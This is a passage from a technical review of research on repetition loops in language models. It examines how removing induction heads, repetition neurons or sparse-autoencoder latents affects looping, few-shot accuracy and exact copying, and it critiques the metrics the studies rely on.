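Two of the studies used Llama-3-8B, which allows a rough comparison. Removing about 31 heads chosen by prefix-matching score reduced the model to guessing on the letter tasks, while removing token heads chosen by Feucht and colleagues' causal score left its translation largely intact. The two methods don't select exactly the same heads (in Llama-2-7B, the causal and attention scores correlate at 0.63), but a difference this large is hard to explain unless the tasks draw on different abilities.

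When removing heads to stop loops, choosing them by prefix-matching score alone risks losing those that also carry task summaries, and with them the model's ability to infer a task. In a model with more than a billion parameters, calculating function-vector scores first and keeping the top-scoring 2% of heads should avoid most of that damage. This would not protect exact quotation, because the heads still being removed are the ones that copy tokens.

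## Removing repetition neurons at different depths

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads but 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so removing neurons allows much finer cuts than removing heads. Some of these cuts might stop loops without touching the heads that copy names and labels. Hiraoka and Inui looked for neurons that drive loops and switched them off. In a second study, with Nhi Hoai Doan, they also measured how this affects few-shot tasks.

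### Finding the neurons

Hiraoka and Inui used four small models: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and the Japanese LLM-jp-3-1.8B. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model by sampling ten tokens at random and letting the model continue greedily. They defined the start of a loop as the point where the repeated passage begins for the second time, and kept only texts with at least 50 tokens on either side of that point.

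They then compared the 30 tokens before the onset with the 30 tokens that start at it. For each neuron n, they averaged the activation over each window and over all 1,000 texts and took the difference,

Δ(n) = ā(n) − a(n)

where a(n) is the average before the onset and ā(n) the average after it. A neuron that averages 0.2 before and 1.5 after would score 1.3. The neurons with the highest scores are the repetition neurons, and the experimenter decides how far down the ranking to go.

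Only a few neurons had remarkably high scores. In Gemma-2B, the top four became more active as the loop continued, much as token probabilities rose with each repeat in Xu and colleagues' experiments. In all four models, the last layer held the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the intermediate layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggested that the intermediate group detects repetition and the final group makes the model reproduce the earlier text. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) also reports neurons that activate within repetitions in protein language models, which work on amino acids instead of words, so such neurons are probably not specific to human language.

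The score only measures a correlation. Looping text is far more predictable than ordinary text, so a neuron that becomes active whenever the model assigns one token a high probability would score highly even if it did nothing to cause the loop. Because the score is an absolute difference, it also favours neurons whose activations are generally large.

Hiraoka and Inui checked whether repetition neurons sit in the same layers as induction heads. In Gemma-2B the two distributions shared two peaks, but the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 of 18 and the largest group of repetition neurons was in layer 18. In Pythia and LLaMA the distributions didn't align strongly. The heads and neurons could still be connected, because a neuron can read what a head wrote to the residual stream several layers earlier.

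### Switching the neurons off during a loop

To test whether the neurons cause loops, Hiraoka and Inui generated another 100 looping texts per model and set the neurons' activations to zero from the point where the repetition began. This reduced the number of looping texts by at most 25%, or 35% with tuned settings. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had a smaller effect. Perplexity changed little, and the text in the example they print stayed grammatical.

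They conclude that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem and leave the other 70% as an open question. The 30% is a rough estimate. With 100 texts, a reduction of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and the 35% reduction is the best result from several settings, so it probably overstates the effect. The 30% also doesn't subtract the reduction from removing random neurons. But if other components take over when repetition neurons are removed, the estimate is too low.

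The intervention starts as the model begins a passage for the second time, which is when a loop is weakest by Xu and colleagues' measurements. The experiment therefore shows that zeroing the neurons can keep some loops from getting established, but it doesn't test whether zeroing them could break a loop that has already run for ten cycles. And since all 100 texts looped to begin with, the number of looping texts could only go down, so the test could not detect whether zeroing the neurons also starts loops in texts that would otherwise have been fine.

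Hiraoka and Inui also ran the reverse experiment, raising the repetition neurons' activations partway through a Gemma-2B text about kitchen sinks. The model finished its sentence and then reproduced one from before the intervention, about how durable and easy to clean stainless steel sinks are, rather than immediately repeating tokens. They take this to mean that the neurons encourage the model to copy its earlier output, not just to produce tokens that are easy to repeat. If they are right, zeroing the neurons could also weaken copying that a user wants, but they ran no few-shot test to check this.

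### Few-shot tasks in Llama-3.1-8B

The second study, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured both repetition and in-context learning. Doan and colleagues found repetition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by the same method and labelled those in roughly the first fifth of the layers "early", those in the fifth around the halfway point "middle" and those in the last fifth "late". They zeroed up to 250 repetition neurons in one of these bands at a time, about 0.05% of all the neurons in the model. They did not test the remaining two fifths of the layers.

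The five tasks are adapted from Crosbie and Shutova. Three use the same kinds of letter string, with "Foo" for patterned strings and "Bar" for random ones. The other two use word pairs, but the "Bar" class now mixes several kinds of pair. In WordSeq 1, "Foo" is still a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" covers four other combinations, a vegetable or body part followed by a vehicle or instrument. In WordSeq 2, "Foo" is a vegetable followed by a vehicle, and "Bar" covers a fruit or piece of furniture followed by an animal or profession. In every task, half the cases are Pattern and half are Non-Pattern.

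Doan and colleagues report recall for each class. Pattern recall is the share of Pattern cases that the model labels "Foo", and Non-Pattern recall is the share of Non-Pattern cases that it labels "Bar". They take the first token the model produces as its answer, so a reply that is neither label counts as wrong. Such a reply could not count as wrong under Crosbie and Shutova's scoring.

The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, with ten examples in the prompt. Each cell gives Pattern recall first and Non-Pattern recall second.

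| Task | 250 middle neurons zeroed | 250 late neurons zeroed | Top 3% of heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | −3.8 / +2.7 | −43.4 / +21.8 | −76.7 / +14.5 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | −2.2 / +2.9 | −55.9 / +24.7 | −77.1 / +18.7 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | −7.0 / +6.6 | −68.0 / +42.6 | −75.4 / +37.9 |
| WordSeq 1 | −1.5 / +0.4 | −38.0 / +4.7 | −53.1 / +3.2 |
| WordSeq 2 | −5.2 / +2.4 | −59.3 / +21.3 | −63.2 / +18.3 |

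Zeroing late neurons lowered Pattern recall by 38 to 68 points, while zeroing middle neurons lowered it by 1.5 to 7 and zeroing early neurons changed it by less than 2. The results were similar with five examples, with drops of 36 to 65 points for late neurons and at most 5 for middle ones. When Doan and colleagues removed random neurons and random heads together, Pattern recall barely changed, so the number of components removed can't explain the losses.

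These results don't fit the idea that middle neurons detect repetition and late neurons only reproduce it. If the model needed middle neurons to detect a pattern, zeroing them should have hurt these tasks. Doan and colleagues point out this mismatch and suggest that later layers can compensate for missing middle neurons. In their conclusion, they still call the two groups detectors and replicators, but they acknowledge that these labels rest entirely on how performance changed after ablation.

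Another possible reason for the difference is that the two interventions were not equally strong. Most repetition neurons are in the late layers, so the top 250 there probably have higher Δ scores than the top 250 in the middle layers. Zeroing 250 neurons would then be a weaker intervention in the middle layers, and this difference in strength would account for part of the apparent effect of depth.

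To remove a head, Doan and colleagues set all its attention weights to zero, which is equivalent to zeroing its output. They write that Pattern recall collapses when they remove "three or more heads", but they almost certainly mean 3% of heads, or 31, because the losses they quote for three heads are those listed for 3%. Removing 1%, about ten heads, changed Pattern recall on the letter tasks by no more than 6 points, so removing three is very unlikely to have made it collapse.

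### How much of the collapse is a change of label

Pattern recall on its own exaggerates the damage, because a model can lose it by answering "Bar" more often. The Repetition task with five examples shows how this works. After Doan and colleagues removed 3% of the heads, Pattern recall fell by 64.3 points and Non-Pattern recall rose by 36.7. The classes are the same size, so accuracy is the average of the two recalls, and it changed by

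(−0.643 + 0.367) / 2 = −0.138

or 13.8 points. Out of 1,000 strings, the model now gets about 322 more of the patterned ones wrong and about 184 more of the random ones right, a net loss of 138. If it answers only "Foo" or "Bar", its share of "Foo" answers fell by about 50 points. Most of what happened in this case is that the model switched labels.

The 13.8-point loss in accuracy is at least 48% of the intact model's margin over guessing, which is what it had learned from the examples. Doan and colleagues' tables list only changes, but these limit what the starting values can have been. Non-Pattern recall rose by 36.7 points and can't exceed 100%, so it began at 63.3% or lower, which means the intact model mislabelled more than a third of the random strings. Removing random heads raised Pattern recall by 5.5 points, so it began at 94.5% or lower. The intact model's accuracy was therefore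 at most 78.9%, the average of those limits, which is 28.9 points above guessing.

With ten examples, accuracy on the same task fell by 31.1 points. By the same reasoning, the intact model scored at most 89.1%, so the ablated model scored at most 58%. The upper limit after ablation is about the same on the other two letter tasks. The ablated models had therefore lost most of their ability to tell the two kinds of string apart, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova's finding that Llama-3-8B performed close to chance on similar tasks.

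Removing just 1% of heads also reduced accuracy considerably. Doan and colleagues describe the effect as modest, which is true of Pattern recall, but with ten examples, Non-Pattern recall fell by 44.4 points on Repetition, 46.5 on Recursion and 38.1 on Centre-embedding. Accuracy on the three tasks therefore fell by 23.5, 23.2 and 16.5 points, compared with 31.1, 29.2 and 18.8 when 3% of heads were removed, so most of the loss came from removing the first ten heads. Pattern recall didn't show this loss because removing ten heads made the model answer "Foo" more often, and removing another 21 made it answer "Bar" more often.

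Converting the neuron results to accuracy leaves the order unchanged but shrinks the gap. On these five tasks with ten examples, zeroing late neurons lowered accuracy by 10.8 to 19.0 points, while zeroing middle neurons barely changed it (−1.4 to +0.4 points).

Removing either late neurons or the top 3% of heads made the model worse at telling the two classes apart, because in every task recall fell more on one class than it rose on the other. Doan and colleagues interpret the rise in Non-Pattern recall as an improvement, arguing that a model without these components is less biased towards seeing repetition and so recognises random strings better. But Non-Pattern recall can also rise because the model answers "Bar" more often, and it would be perfect if the model answered "Bar" to everything.

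It isn't clear why the model moves away from "Foo". It may have lost some of its ability to recognise patterns, or it may have lost a tendency to favour one label. "Foo" always marked the Pattern class, and the model moved away from it even in the word tasks, where no word in the pair repeats. The mix of examples in the prompt could also matter. Doan and colleagues say they balanced the classes, but five examples can't be split evenly, and their sample prompt for the Repetition task has four strings labelled "Foo" and one labelled "Bar". A model that tends to copy the more common label would favour "Foo" on such a prompt, and would stop doing so if it could no longer copy. Swapping the labels, so that "Bar" marks the patterned strings, would show which explanation is right. If the model then moved away from "Bar", it would have lost some ability to recognise patterns.

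### Removing heads and neurons together

Doan and colleagues also removed the top 3% of heads and the top 250 late neurons together. Pattern recall fell by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. In the worst case it fell by 96 points, so it must have started at 96% or higher and ended at 4% or lower, which means the model almost never answered "Foo" afterwards. Non-Pattern recall rose, as it had in the separate ablations, but even if it reached 100%, accuracy in the worst case would be at most 52%.

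In the proposed cascade, induction heads detect a repeated structure and then activate repetition neurons, which push the model to repeat. The heads are thought to come first because removing them alone did more damage than removing the neurons alone. But zeroing the neurons after removing the heads added a good deal of damage. It would have added none if the neurons acted only on a signal from the heads, because removing the heads would already have silenced them. Either the late neurons get part of their input from elsewhere, or heads outside the top 3% supply the same signal. Recording the neurons' activations with the heads removed would test the cascade directly, since the neurons should stop activating if it exists.

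The combined ablation also reduced Pattern recall the most in Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. Removing heads alone had less consistent effects. Non-Pattern recall moved in opposite directions in Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, which is another reason not to interpret changes in that class as a general gain in recognising random input.

### What happened to loops

To measure the effect on repetition, Doan and colleagues followed Hiraoka and Inui's method. They took 100 greedy generations that looped and removed components starting where the loop began. Zeroing late repetition neurons cut the number of looping texts by up to 40%, while zeroing early ones had a negligible effect. Zeroing middle neurons also reduced the number. They plot this reduction and call it substantial but don't give a percentage, although their main recommendation depends on it.

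When Doan and colleagues removed the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, loops dropped sharply, but removing random heads also stopped some loops. When they removed more than 3% of the heads by prefix-matching score, loops became more common again.

They take this rebound as a sign that only a small subset of heads causes loops. That would explain why removing more heads doesn't reduce loops further, but not why the number of loops rises again. A likelier explanation for the rise is that the model was breaking down. In the few-shot tests, Doan and colleagues saw broken outputs from Llama-3.1-8B once they had removed enough heads. Hiraoka and Inui had already found that disturbing random neurons can cause loops.

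Disturbing the model can also end a repetition loop, particularly at the onset, when the loop has had little time to reinforce itself. Some of the reduction in repetition after zeroing middle-layer neurons may therefore come from the disturbance rather than from the loss of repetition neurons specifically.

### Sentiment analysis and translation in three models

Doan and colleagues also tested the neuron ablations on two ordinary tasks. The first was labelling film reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative, which they scored with F1. F1 combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class (1 is perfect). The second was translating Czech, German and Chinese sentences from WMT19 into English, which they scored with BLEU. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

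The table gives F1 on SST-2 with the model intact and with 250 neurons zeroed, and the range of BLEU changes across the three languages, with and without examples.

| Model | F1 intact, no examples | F1 intact, 5 examples | F1 middle zeroed, 5 examples | F1 late zeroed, 5 examples | BLEU change, middle | BLEU change, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.896 | 0.857 | −0.8 to +0.2 | −12.0 to −3.6 |
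| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.937 | 0.932 | −0.5 to +1.0 | −0.6 to +2.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.810 | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.937 | −0.5 to +1.7 | −0.8 to +0.9 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the results resemble those on the pattern tasks. Zeroing middle neurons barely changed sentiment analysis (SST-2) or translation, while zeroing late neurons lowered F1 on SST-2 by 3.2 points and badly damaged translation. The SST-2 drop appeared only when the prompt included examples. Without examples, the model scored 0.894 with its late neurons zeroed, slightly above the intact model. This suggests that late neurons help the model use the examples, or at least that examples hurt performance when these neurons are zeroed. Zeroing random late neurons raised the five-example score by 1.2 points, to 0.901, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

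But SST-2 is a weak test of few-shot ability in this model. The intact model did no better with five examples (0.889) than with none (0.891), so an ablation had no gain to remove. The unchanged score after zeroing middle neurons is therefore little evidence about learning from examples. Of the three models, only LLaMA-2-13B gained from the examples, by 13.2 points, so it is the only one where the task could detect a loss. With examples, zeroing middle neurons lowered its score by 0.4 points and zeroing late neurons lowered it by 0.5, so depth made almost no difference.

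Translation didn't show the contrast in the other two models either. Zeroing late repetition neurons caused large losses in Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.7 to 2.9 BLEU when it had no examples, and LLaMA-2-13B never lost more than 0.8. Doan and colleagues write that zeroing these neurons makes translation collapse entirely, which doesn't fit all of these results.

They cite a third measure, BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a translation with that of the reference. They write that zeroing late neurons lowered it in 17 of 18 experiments and zeroing middle neurons in only 3, but their tables show falls in 11 and 6. Zeroing late neurons still lowered the score more often, but the 11 falls include all six Llama-3.1-8B experiments. In the other 12 experiments, the score fell in 5 when late neurons were zeroed and in 3 when middle neurons were. Most of those changes are a few thousandths.

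Translation could have provided a second test of whether the ablation reduces repetition. Doan and colleagues report Distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number. "The cat the cat the cat" contains five such sequences but only two different ones, so it scores 0.4. A text that stops looping should score higher, but in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing middle neurons lowered Distinct-2 by 0.003 to 0.005 in every setting. This measure therefore doesn't support Doan and colleagues' claim that the ablation reduced degenerate repetition in translation. Most translations may not have been repetitive to begin with, which would have left little for the ablation to improve.

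When the prompt contained no examples, zeroing middle neurons in Qwen raised Distinct-2 by 0.02 to 0.04. Zeroing late neurons raised it by 0.105 for German and 0.083 for Chinese, and BLEU rose too, so late neurons would have been the better ones to remove for translation with Qwen. But in Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing late neurons lowered Distinct-2 by up to 0.07, so removing neurons that are supposed to cause repetition seems to have made its translations more repetitive.

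### Whether middle neurons resolve the trade-off

Doan and colleagues recommend zeroing repetition neurons in the middle layers to reduce loops while keeping in-context learning. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B support this. Accuracy on the pattern tasks changed by less than 2 points, translation lost less than one BLEU point, and fewer texts looped. They measured both looping and in-context learning in the same model with the same 250 neurons, which most research on loops does not do.

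The results don't establish that removing middle-layer neurons offers a better tradeoff between loops and accuracy than a weaker intervention at another depth. Suppose zeroing 250 middle neurons stops 15 loops out of 100 and lowers accuracy by only one point, and zeroing 60 late neurons does the same. Depth would then be irrelevant, and only the strength of the intervention would matter. Doan and colleagues varied the number of neurons in their experiments, so a fair comparison would find the number in each band of layers that stops the same number of loops, then compare accuracy. Even then, the result might not carry over to other models, since Qwen and LLaMA-2-13B behaved so differently on translation.

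The two measurements also differ in timing. In the loop experiments, the neurons were active until the loop began. In the few-shot tests, they were apparently already off while the model read its examples. Leaving the neurons off all the time reduces few-shot performance and has an unknown effect on texts that don't loop. Switching them off only when a loop starts would avoid most of the loss in few-shot performance, so the late neurons might be usable too. But this would require a detector that can distinguish the start of a loop from correct repetition of a clause or the chorus of a song, and the two can look identical at the second occurrence.

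The largest gap in the evidence is exact copying. None of the tests requires the model to repeat a random string, quote a sentence or reproduce a rare name throughout a long text. In all five pattern tasks, the model answers with one of two labels it has just seen several times. Sentiment analysis also requires only a label, and translation mostly requires words that aren't in the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found that models without their token induction heads can paraphrase a passage they should copy, but can still translate from examples. A model that had lost exact copying in this way could pass every test used to support the recommendation for middle neurons.

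Such a loss is plausible because Hiraoka and Inui's method selects neurons that are active while a model repeats earlier text word for word, which is also what a model does when it quotes accurately. The later layers may compensate, as Doan and colleagues think they do on the pattern tasks, but quoting requires the model to choose every token from the whole vocabulary rather than choose between two labels. A simple test would be to zero the same 250 middle neurons while the model copies random strings and ordinary sentences, then compare the share of tokens it reproduces exactly with the share after zeroing 250 random neurons from the same layers.

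## Scaling down heads and switching off sparse-autoencoder latents

Doan and colleagues ran few-shot tests after zeroing neurons. Two other studies from 2025 intervened more gently but judged the harm mainly by perplexity. Wang and colleagues, in their withdrawn preprint, scaled down the output of induction heads as the model generated text. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues switched off sparse-autoencoder latents. Both groups report less repetition, but neither measured few-shot accuracy or exact copying afterwards, so their claim that these methods do little harm depends on what perplexity can detect.

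### How perplexity can hide a lost ability

For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. Because this is an average, a large loss on a few tokens looks the same as a small loss on many.

Suppose a model can predict one token in 100 only by exact copying, such as the second mention of an unusual surname, and an ablation lowers the probability of those tokens from 0.90 to 0.15. The model now gets most of them wrong, but the average log probability falls by only (ln 6)/100, or 0.018, so perplexity rises by just 1.8%. Wang and colleagues report the same increase, from 2.21 to 2.25. Their result doesn't show that the model lost much of its ability to copy exactly, but it doesn't rule that out.

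Gains on some tokens can also cancel losses on others. In Olsson and colleagues' *Harry Potter* example, suppressing induction heads should make "Dursleys" harder to predict and the first "Mrs Potter" easier, and the average would partly hide both changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a similar effect in quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits to save memory. A quantized model's log probabilities looked like the original model's with symmetric noise added. This noise averages out to zero, so perplexity stays the same even when the noise is strong enough to degrade the generated text. The paper recommends also reporting KL divergence, which measures how far the two models' predictions differ at each token. KL divergence is never negative, so differences at one token can't cancel those at another.

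Research on compression has found several cases where perplexity did not reveal a loss of ability. In *Compressing LLMs* (2023), the perplexity of three Vicuna models barely changed until compression had removed about half of their weights, but their abilities changed earlier. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports that a pruning method called Wanda left a model fairly good at classifying financial texts but largely destroyed its ability to answer numerical questions. Perplexity ranked the compression methods correctly for classification but not for numerical questions, where GPTQ did worse than AWQ on every test despite having better perplexity. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) also finds that perplexity tracks accuracy on tasks that reward fluency but not on reasoning tasks.

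Long answers may be especially vulnerable. According to *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), what a model loses first depends on how much of the answer it has to produce, how securely it held the task before the damage, and how familiar the answer is. A few-shot label is often a single token, while a quoted clause can be dozens. If a model copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, it reproduces a 50-token clause without error about 95% of the time. At 99% per token, this drops to 61%, though perplexity on those tokens would differ by less than 1%.

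None of these studies targeted copying components, so we can't use them to determine how much descaling or deactivation reduces copying. They do show that stable perplexity is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

### Scaling down induction heads as the text gets longer

To measure how far induction heads drown out the rest of the model, Wang and colleagues split the logits into the part that comes from induction heads, l_ind, and the part that comes from the other heads, l_other, and compute a dominance ratio,

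τ = ‖l_ind‖ / (‖l_ind‖ + ‖l_other‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector. They call induction heads "toxic" when the ratio reaches 0.65, at which point their contribution is almost 1.9 times as large as that of all the other heads.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio rose sharply while the model repeated itself, but it stayed relatively low on two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its predictions over the vocabulary, fell more than five times as fast when the ratio was above the threshold as when it was below 0.5.

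But the repetitive text came from a test in which Wang and colleagues asked the model to repeat something 512 times, so the ratio was high while the model was doing what the user wanted. Exam questions need little exact copying, and comparing them with this repetitive text doesn't show that the ratio can distinguish a loop from an accurate quotation. It probably can't, because induction heads should dominate whenever earlier text determines the next token.

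Wang and colleagues also argue that the model's entropy should fall by at least τ · log|V| in one step on average, where |V| is the vocabulary size. This bound assumes that the model considered every token equally likely beforehand. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so at a ratio of τ = 0.65 the entropy would have to fall by about 7.8 nats. But the entropy they measured started at only 4.8 nats, so the bound can't hold here, and the case for descaling rests on the experiments.

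They used synthetic copying tasks to find the induction heads and selected the top 2% of heads. During generation, they divided the output of each of these heads by log(t + c), where t is the generation step and c is a constant they set to 2. The table shows the fraction of a head's output that remains under this rule, the same rule with c = 10, and the two alternatives they tried.

| Step | Logarithmic, c = 2 | Logarithmic, c = 10 | Linear (1/t) | Constant |
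|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

Wang and colleagues prove that descaling lowers the dominance ratio. For example, a ratio of 0.65 would fall to 0.43 at step 10 and 0.29 at step 100. But descaling any heads would lower their ratio, because the ratio measures the heads' share of the output and descaling shrinks their contribution. This is true whether the heads are producing a useful copy or a loop.

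The reduction depends only on the step number, whether or not the text is looping. The heads still have 40% of their output when a loop begins at step 10. But if a model writes a 500-token summary of a contract and then quotes a clause, the heads that should copy the clause have only 16% of theirs.

A weakened head can still copy correctly if the token it copies keeps the highest logit, so the damage might appear suddenly. Suppose the induction heads add 10 to the logit of the right surname, and a more common surname would lead by 2 without them. With c = 2, the model would write the right surname up to step 146, where the heads still add slightly more than 2, and the wrong one from step 147. This example ignores effects on later layers, but it shows how a method could pass every test on short answers and still fail late in a document.

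A standard few-shot test would have this weakness, because if the answer is one token long, the heads keep 91% of their output and the model should do almost as well as before. However, Wang and colleagues are not entirely clear about what t counts. They call it the generation step but also write that the divisor grows with sequence position. If the prompt counts towards t, the heads would already be down to about 16% of their output after 500 tokens of solved examples.

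They write that a large c, such as 10, restricts induction heads too much and impairs in-context learning, but that c = 2 doesn't compromise the model's core capabilities. They give no in-context learning scores for either setting. The claim about c = 10 is plausible for short answers, since the table shows that it more than halves the heads' output at the first step. By step 100, the two settings are nearly the same, so if c = 10 harms late copying, c = 2 should too.

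Their evidence on cost is the perplexity of text that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated in storytelling, technical writing and conversation. It was 2.21 without descaling, 2.25 with logarithmic descaling, 2.27 with linear descaling and 2.31 when they halved the heads' output throughout. (The table gives c = 2 for the logarithmic version, but the text gives c = 10.)

The result for linear descaling suggests that perplexity is not a very sensitive measure. It rose by less than 3%, even though the heads have only 1% of their output left by step 100. A model that paraphrased instead of quoting, as in Feucht and colleagues' experiments, could also score well. Perplexity also didn't follow the strength of the intervention. Halving the output gave the highest perplexity of all, although it is milder than linear descaling from the third step onwards.

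Wang and colleagues are more cautious in their limitations section than in the rest of the paper. They acknowledge that suppressing induction heads could weaken in-context learning and that this could be a trade-off in practice.

### Did the model repeat 512 times or 119?

The main test of descaling asked the model for 512 repetitions. Wang and colleagues write that with descaling the model accurately followed requests for up to 512 repetitions, the most they tried, while the unmodified model repeated uncontrollably. But in their table comparing the scaling rules, the "final generated target token" in the 512-repetition test is 118.9 for logarithmic descaling and 186.7 for linear descaling. For halving, the table gives only "OOD", which presumably stands for "out of distribution".

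If the figure of 119 counts repetitions, the model with logarithmic descaling stopped after 23% of the 512 the user asked for. Linear descaling came closer to the target, but they say logarithmic descaling worked best. That would make sense if they considered fewer repetitions better, but then the test rewards a model for not following the request. If 119 is instead the distance from 512, logarithmic descaling would be better than linear, but still inaccurate.

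The first reading may show damaged copying. If each repetition takes one token, the induction heads have about 21% of their output left at the 119th repetition. By then they may have been too weak to keep the repetition going, so the model generated something else. Language models also count poorly, so the model may instead have lost count. Asking it to copy a list of 512 different words would separate the two explanations, because it would not need to count.

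This test is also weak evidence about loops, because the model was supposed to repeat and then stop at the right time. A method could make a model stop sooner without making it less likely to start looping in ordinary text.

Wang withdrew the paper with only the comment "Need to be refined", so it isn't known whether this discrepancy contributed to the withdrawal. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* still cites the paper as evidence linking induction heads to repetition.

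### Finding latents by steering

Yao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To choose layers, they gave the models inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" and measured how strongly each layer favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson". They kept the two layers with the largest effect in each model.

They then tested the latents in those layers by steering, which adds a latent's direction to the residual stream instead of subtracting it. They added each latent at 1.5 to 2 times its original activation, asked the steered model questions, and gave its answers a repeat score. A latent counted as a repetition latent if its answers scored 0.4 or more, a threshold they chose after people had judged 100 pairs of texts. Each layer yielded 10 to 14 such latents for each of the three question sets.

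Many of the latents respond to a topic, with descriptions that include personal names, dates, mathematical notation, the name "John", craft beer and *Game of Thrones*. When the researchers amplified a latent for periods of time, Gemma answered a physics question by writing "period" over and over. Forcing a model towards one topic may be enough to make it repeat the topic's main word. This selection method therefore finds latents that can cause repetition when amplified far above their normal level, but they may not be the latents that cause spontaneous loops.

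As a control, Yao and colleagues amplified the same number of randomly chosen "common" latents, and repeat scores hardly changed. But they define a common latent as one that scores below 0.4 when amplified. This result was almost guaranteed because the control group contained only latents already known to cause little repetition. When they switched off repetition latents, they did not switch off an equal number of other latents for comparison. Hiraoka and Inui's experiments with random neurons suggest that such a control matters.

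### What deactivation did to repeat scores

Yao and colleagues tested the models on enumeration questions such as "List types of cheese", academic questions and questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The table shows the unmodified model's average repeat score, and then its score with all the repetition latents in a layer switched off.

| Model and layer | Enumeration | Academic | Natural Questions |
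|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.19 → 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.24 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.19 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.15 → 0.14 |

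A model's unmodified scores should be the same in both rows, but they differ by up to 0.04, which gives an idea of the noise. All the drops on academic questions and Natural Questions are smaller than that. On enumeration questions, five of the six drops are larger, and the biggest, in GPT-2, cuts the score almost in half. Deactivation thus seems to reduce repetition mainly in answers that were already repetitive, as the researchers also conclude. However, switching off only the most influential tenth of the latents in Gemma's layer 24 raised the enumeration score from 0.29 to 0.36.

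These scores are hard to interpret because they count single words. Yao and colleagues define the score with a weighted formula, but several of the scores they print beside sample answers match a simpler count, the share of words that have already appeared in the text. For example, a good answer saying that the Vatican is on the west bank of the Tiber has no loop in it but scores 0.16, because five of its 31 words are repeats of "the", "of" or "is".

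Most of the scores after deactivation are only a little higher than that, so they may reflect ordinary prose. But useful repetition also raises the score, as when a biography keeps using its subject's name. Longer texts also tend to score higher because common words recur, so an intervention can lower the score by making answers shorter.

The Vatican example also shows how much the repetition score depends on which words are counted. The unmodified model's text scored 0.06 higher than the text generated with latents switched off, but only the unmodified text, which scored 0.22, includes the question. Without the question, 5 of its remaining 33 words are repeats, which gives 0.15, slightly lower than the score with latents switched off.

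### Perplexity after deactivation

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues compared switching off repetition latents with several ways of choosing the next token. The table gives the unmodified model's perplexity under greedy decoding, then the model's perplexity with those latents switched off.

| Model | Enumeration | Academic | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8.70 → 23.14 | 8.70 → 14.53 | 7.41 → 22.51 |
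| Gemma-2-2B | 8.53 → 17.23 | 54.14 → 8.84 | 5.02 → 14.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.72 → 10.39 | 14.62 → 11.17 | 4.98 → 3.97 |

Deactivation worsened perplexity in five of the nine comparisons, although Yao and colleagues conclude that it did not significantly harm perplexity. Perplexity roughly doubled for Gemma on enumeration questions and tripled for GPT-2 on Natural Questions. It improved for Llama on all three sets and improved greatly for Gemma on academic questions.

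A rise in perplexity doesn't necessarily mean the model was damaged, though. The researchers appear to have measured perplexity on the models' own answers, and loops are easy to predict. With GPT-2, beam search, which follows several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, gave the most repetitive answers and the lowest perplexity on all three question sets. On Natural Questions, its repeat score was 0.51 and its perplexity 4.39, compared with 0.18 and 7.41 for greedy decoding. Breaking loops should therefore raise perplexity even if the model is otherwise unharmed, and a low perplexity doesn't show that a model is working well.

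Measuring perplexity on a fixed human-written text would avoid this problem, because every version of the model would be scored on the same words. The result would still be an average over all the words in the text. Reporting perplexity separately for names and phrases that have already occurred would come much closer to measuring copying.

With latents switched off, repeat scores in this experiment were between 0.10 and 0.14. On enumeration questions, they were 0.13 for all three models, well below the 0.18 to 0.25 in the earlier table, so the settings can't have been identical. Top-k sampling, a common method that leaves the model unchanged, picks at random among the k most probable tokens. On these questions it did about as well as switching off latents in the two smaller models, with scores of 0.14 in Gemma and 0.13 in GPT-2, but worse in Llama, with 0.19.

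### The four questions about usefulness

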